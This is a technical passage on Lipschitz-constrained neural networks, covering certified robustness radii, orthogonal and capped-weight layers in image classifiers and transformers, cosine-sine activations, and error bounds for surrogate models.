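*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the standard certificate for a classifier. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1 in Euclidean length, no input change shorter than the certified radius can change the predicted class. The certified radius is the highest score's lead over the next highest, divided by √2. The same radius applies to surrogate errors, because an output error of length E changes the difference between two scores by at most √2·E. An input with certified radius ε therefore keeps its class in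 any surrogate whose local errors add up to less than ε.

### Enforcing the limit

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to control a layer's Lipschitz constant. The first adds a penalty to the training loss, such as a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² in the Frobenius norm, which is zero when W is orthogonal. Training usually ends close to an orthogonal matrix but not exactly at one, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee a particular constant. The second computes the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training step so that they stay orthogonal.

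Orthogonal matrices are popular because they preserve the length of every vector. A matrix of norm 1 can still shrink vectors in most directions, and after many such layers little of the input may be left.

The activation function also affects how tight the product bound is. The earlier network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a product bound of 2, although its true constant is 1. To certify a constant of 1 with the product bound, the network would have to output |x|/2. An activation function that takes the absolute value directly avoids this factor of 2.

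Residual layers need a different design because their usual bound is 1 plus the constant of the update. Convex potential layers, or CPL, have the form

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Since ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, the update multiplies an error's component in any direction by a factor between 0 and −2, and the whole layer never enlarges an error. The formula guarantees the kind of opposition that Chen and colleagues measured on average in language models.

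### Image classifiers with orthogonal layers

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest networks of this kind. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by an approximately orthogonal one. The approximation errors would accumulate, so after every pass through the data the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. They therefore mix neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels. The activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The networks have no attention layers, whose standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

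The table compares LipNeXt with networks that use the block reflector layers from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). These layers are another way to compute orthogonal matrices from unrestricted parameters. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Radii are Euclidean, and 0.14 is 36/255 rounded.

| Test set and network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
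|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, block reflector | 86 million | yes | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, block reflector | 68 million | yes | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

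Ordinary classifiers commonly exceed 80% on ImageNet, so the loss of accuracy there is still more than 20 percentage points. The extra computation can be modest. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions.

Adding layers no longer makes the bound too loose to be useful. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, with a radius of 1, LipNeXt networks with 32, 64 and 128 layers reached certified accuracies of 26.2%, 26.9% and 26.8%. If the product bound had grown by even 10% per layer, certification would have been impractical at 128 layers.

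The guarantee for a surrogate still requires very small local errors. With 32 layers and a certified radius of 0.14, they can average at most 0.0044. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 194. If the layers preserve this length, each layer's error can average only about 1/44,000 of the length of its activation. Rounding to 16-bit numbers can change a weight by about 1/2,000 of its value, which is probably too much. The bound is no longer vacuous, but it doesn't certify the coarse rounding that engineers use.

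### Transformers with capped weights

In 2025, researchers trained transformers whose Lipschitz bound stayed limited throughout training. They measured the size of each position's vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. They measured the size of a whole text's activations by the largest RMS at any position.

After every training step, the training program caps the norm of each weight matrix. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix. A gentler method, the spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value σ with s = σ − ασ³ and then replaces s with s + αs³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.5 hardly changes. The method relies on the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum norm, so the program can choose α large enough to undo any growth beyond the cap. In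 practice, the fast form of spectral normalization overshot its cap by about 10%, so a strict Lipschitz certificate must use the measured norms.

The researchers removed layer normalization and changed each residual layer to

(1 − α)h + α·φ(h),

where α is now 1 divided by the number of residual layers. If the update φ has constant K, the layer multiplies errors by at most (1 − α) + αK, which is at most 1 whenever K is.

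They compute the bound for the whole network in two passes:

1. The first pass limits the size of the activations. Token vectors start with an RMS of at most 1, and the weight norms limit how much each block can add.
2. The second pass bounds each block's constant and multiplies the resulting factors for the residual layers.

For a feed-forward block, K is at most the product of its two weight norms, because the network uses GELU divided by its steepest slope, about 1.13. The published formula divides by 1.13 again, apparently by mistake. Correcting this would raise the network's bound by at most 13% per feed-forward block.

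Attention compares positions using vectors called queries and keys and then averages vectors called values. The researchers divide the dot products of queries and keys by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. The constant of this operation is then at most the larger of 1 and

‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖),

where the three norms are limits on the sizes of the values, queries and keys. All three grow in proportion to the incoming activations, so the bound grows with the square of the activation limit.

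On Shakespeare's text, a model with three blocks and about 2 million parameters had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Loosening the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20.

Models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text had much worse results. These models predict the next token from a large vocabulary, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the figure for characters.

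| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No cap, ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text. Its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees only that a local error of 10⁻⁶ in the token vectors stays below 10²⁵⁸ at the output. Two predicted probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway, so the bound gives no useful limit on their error.

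Most of the exponent in 10²⁶⁴ comes from activation sizes that the bound allows but that the network never approached in testing, so the bound doesn't mean that the network enlarges any error by that factor. With every weight norm at 16, the first pass lets activations grow about 47-fold in each of the 12 pairs of attention and feed-forward blocks, reaching about 10¹⁸ before the last pair. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation entry exceeded 160. The second pass then squares the inflated limit in every attention block.

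The network also used 8-bit arithmetic for the matrix multiplications in its blocks. The rounding errors were far larger than 10⁻⁶, yet the network predicted text as well as the baseline. Ordinary errors therefore grow far less than the bound allows. Worst-case growth could still be large, since neither test included a search for the most harmful input or error.

### Cosine and sine activations

Kuang and colleagues keep the plain product bound but choose an activation function that makes it less wasteful. Their function turns each number v into two numbers,

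λ cos(v/λ) and λ sin(v/λ),

where λ is a positive scale that training adjusts. The slopes of the two outputs are −sin(v/λ) and cos(v/λ), whose squares always add up to 1. A very small change in v therefore produces an equally long change in the output, whereas an inactive ReLU neuron erases it. Adjusting λ also lets training rescale neurons without changing the activation's constant.

One training method tries to keep the product bound near a target by adding μ times the bound to the training loss. Every 200 steps, it multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ rises when the bound is above the target and falls when it is below.

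They compared this method with four kinds of ReLU layer built on semidefinite constraints, including CPL and Sandwich layers, which build LipSDP's condition into the weights. They trained all the networks to classify handwritten digits under each of ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. The table gives the training loss for three of the limits.

| Limit | CPL | Sandwich | ReLU, product bound | Cosine-sine, product bound |
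|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

CPL had the lowest training loss at the three tightest limits, and cosine-sine networks had the lowest at the other seven. At the three loosest limits, even ReLU networks trained with the product bound had lower training loss than all four semidefinite methods. However, test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so these differences hardly affected the classifications.

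The cosine-sine networks had a clearer advantage as autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1, they had the lowest reconstruction error at all five sizes tested, 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks did about as well as the linear method or worse.

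The autoencoders' limit of 1 holds in a norm that each network learns during training, not in Euclidean length. Converting the guarantee to Euclidean length multiplies the limit by the condition number of the matrix that defines the norm, and Kuang and colleagues do not bound that number. A surrogate's error bound would need the same conversion.

### Is the limit or the loose bound to blame?

Training with an enforced Lipschitz bound can reduce accuracy for two reasons. The task may need a more sensitive function than the limit allows, or the bound may exclude networks whose true Lipschitz constant is well within the limit.

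A Lipschitz limit of 1 barely restricts classification alone, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant brings the constant down to 1 without changing any decision. Accuracy falls when the network must also keep the top score well ahead of the others. Both LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have a constant of at most 1, but the one trained for a radius of 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for 0.14. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a network with a constant of 1 reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained for accuracy, but its certified accuracy was 0%.

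Loose bounds also limit how well a network can fit its training data. Within each comparison by Kuang and colleagues, the digit classifiers all had the same Lipschitz limit, yet their training losses differed by factors of more than 50. These differences must therefore come from the architectures and the ways of enforcing the limit. When they searched for the pairs of inputs that the autoencoders pushed furthest apart, they found constants of 0.52 to 0.76 for cosine-sine networks and only 0.09 to 0.46 for CPL. Such a search can miss the worst pair, but the results suggest that the CPL networks were much less sensitive than the limit allowed.

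A network that uses all the sensitivity its Lipschitz bound permits doesn't necessarily perform well. Autoencoders whose activation function sorts the coordinates had measured Lipschitz constants of up to 0.99 but reconstructed images no better than the linear method. Performance also depends on the kinds of function that the architecture can easily represent.

The large transformers' low accuracy is probably due more to the way the bound is computed and to the architecture than to the limit itself. Random token vectors with an RMS of 1 are about 1.4 apart, so a function with a constant of 10 could change every token's score by up to 14 when a single token of the text changes. That is enough to make one token a million times more likely relative to another. Scores that stay within this limit on real texts can always be extended to the inputs in between without exceeding it. Very accurate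 predictions are therefore compatible with a true constant of about 10, although a transformer of this size might be unable to represent such a function. Training reached 21.2% accuracy under this particular bound, and a tighter bound might allow much better models with the same guarantee.

Training can also shrink the product bound without lowering accuracy. In the study that trained the transformers, two small CIFAR-10 classifiers both reached about 45% accuracy, but the bound was 7,619 with ordinary weight decay and 15.2 with the soft cap.

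### Surrogates of existing models

A developer who plans to replace layers later could train the original network with these constraints from the start. The bound given by the sum of local errors would then apply to the network people use. Retraining an existing model with capped weights has the same drawback as retraining it for interval bounds, because the guarantee covers only the new network.

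Training the constrained network to imitate the original doesn't close this gap. Let f be the original, g the constrained imitation and g′ a surrogate of g. The triangle inequality gives

‖f(x) − g′(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − g′(x)‖.

The constraint provably bounds the second term. Imitation training makes the first term small on the training examples, but bounding it in the worst case over all other inputs would need a separate proof about f, whose Lipschitz constant may be huge or unknown.
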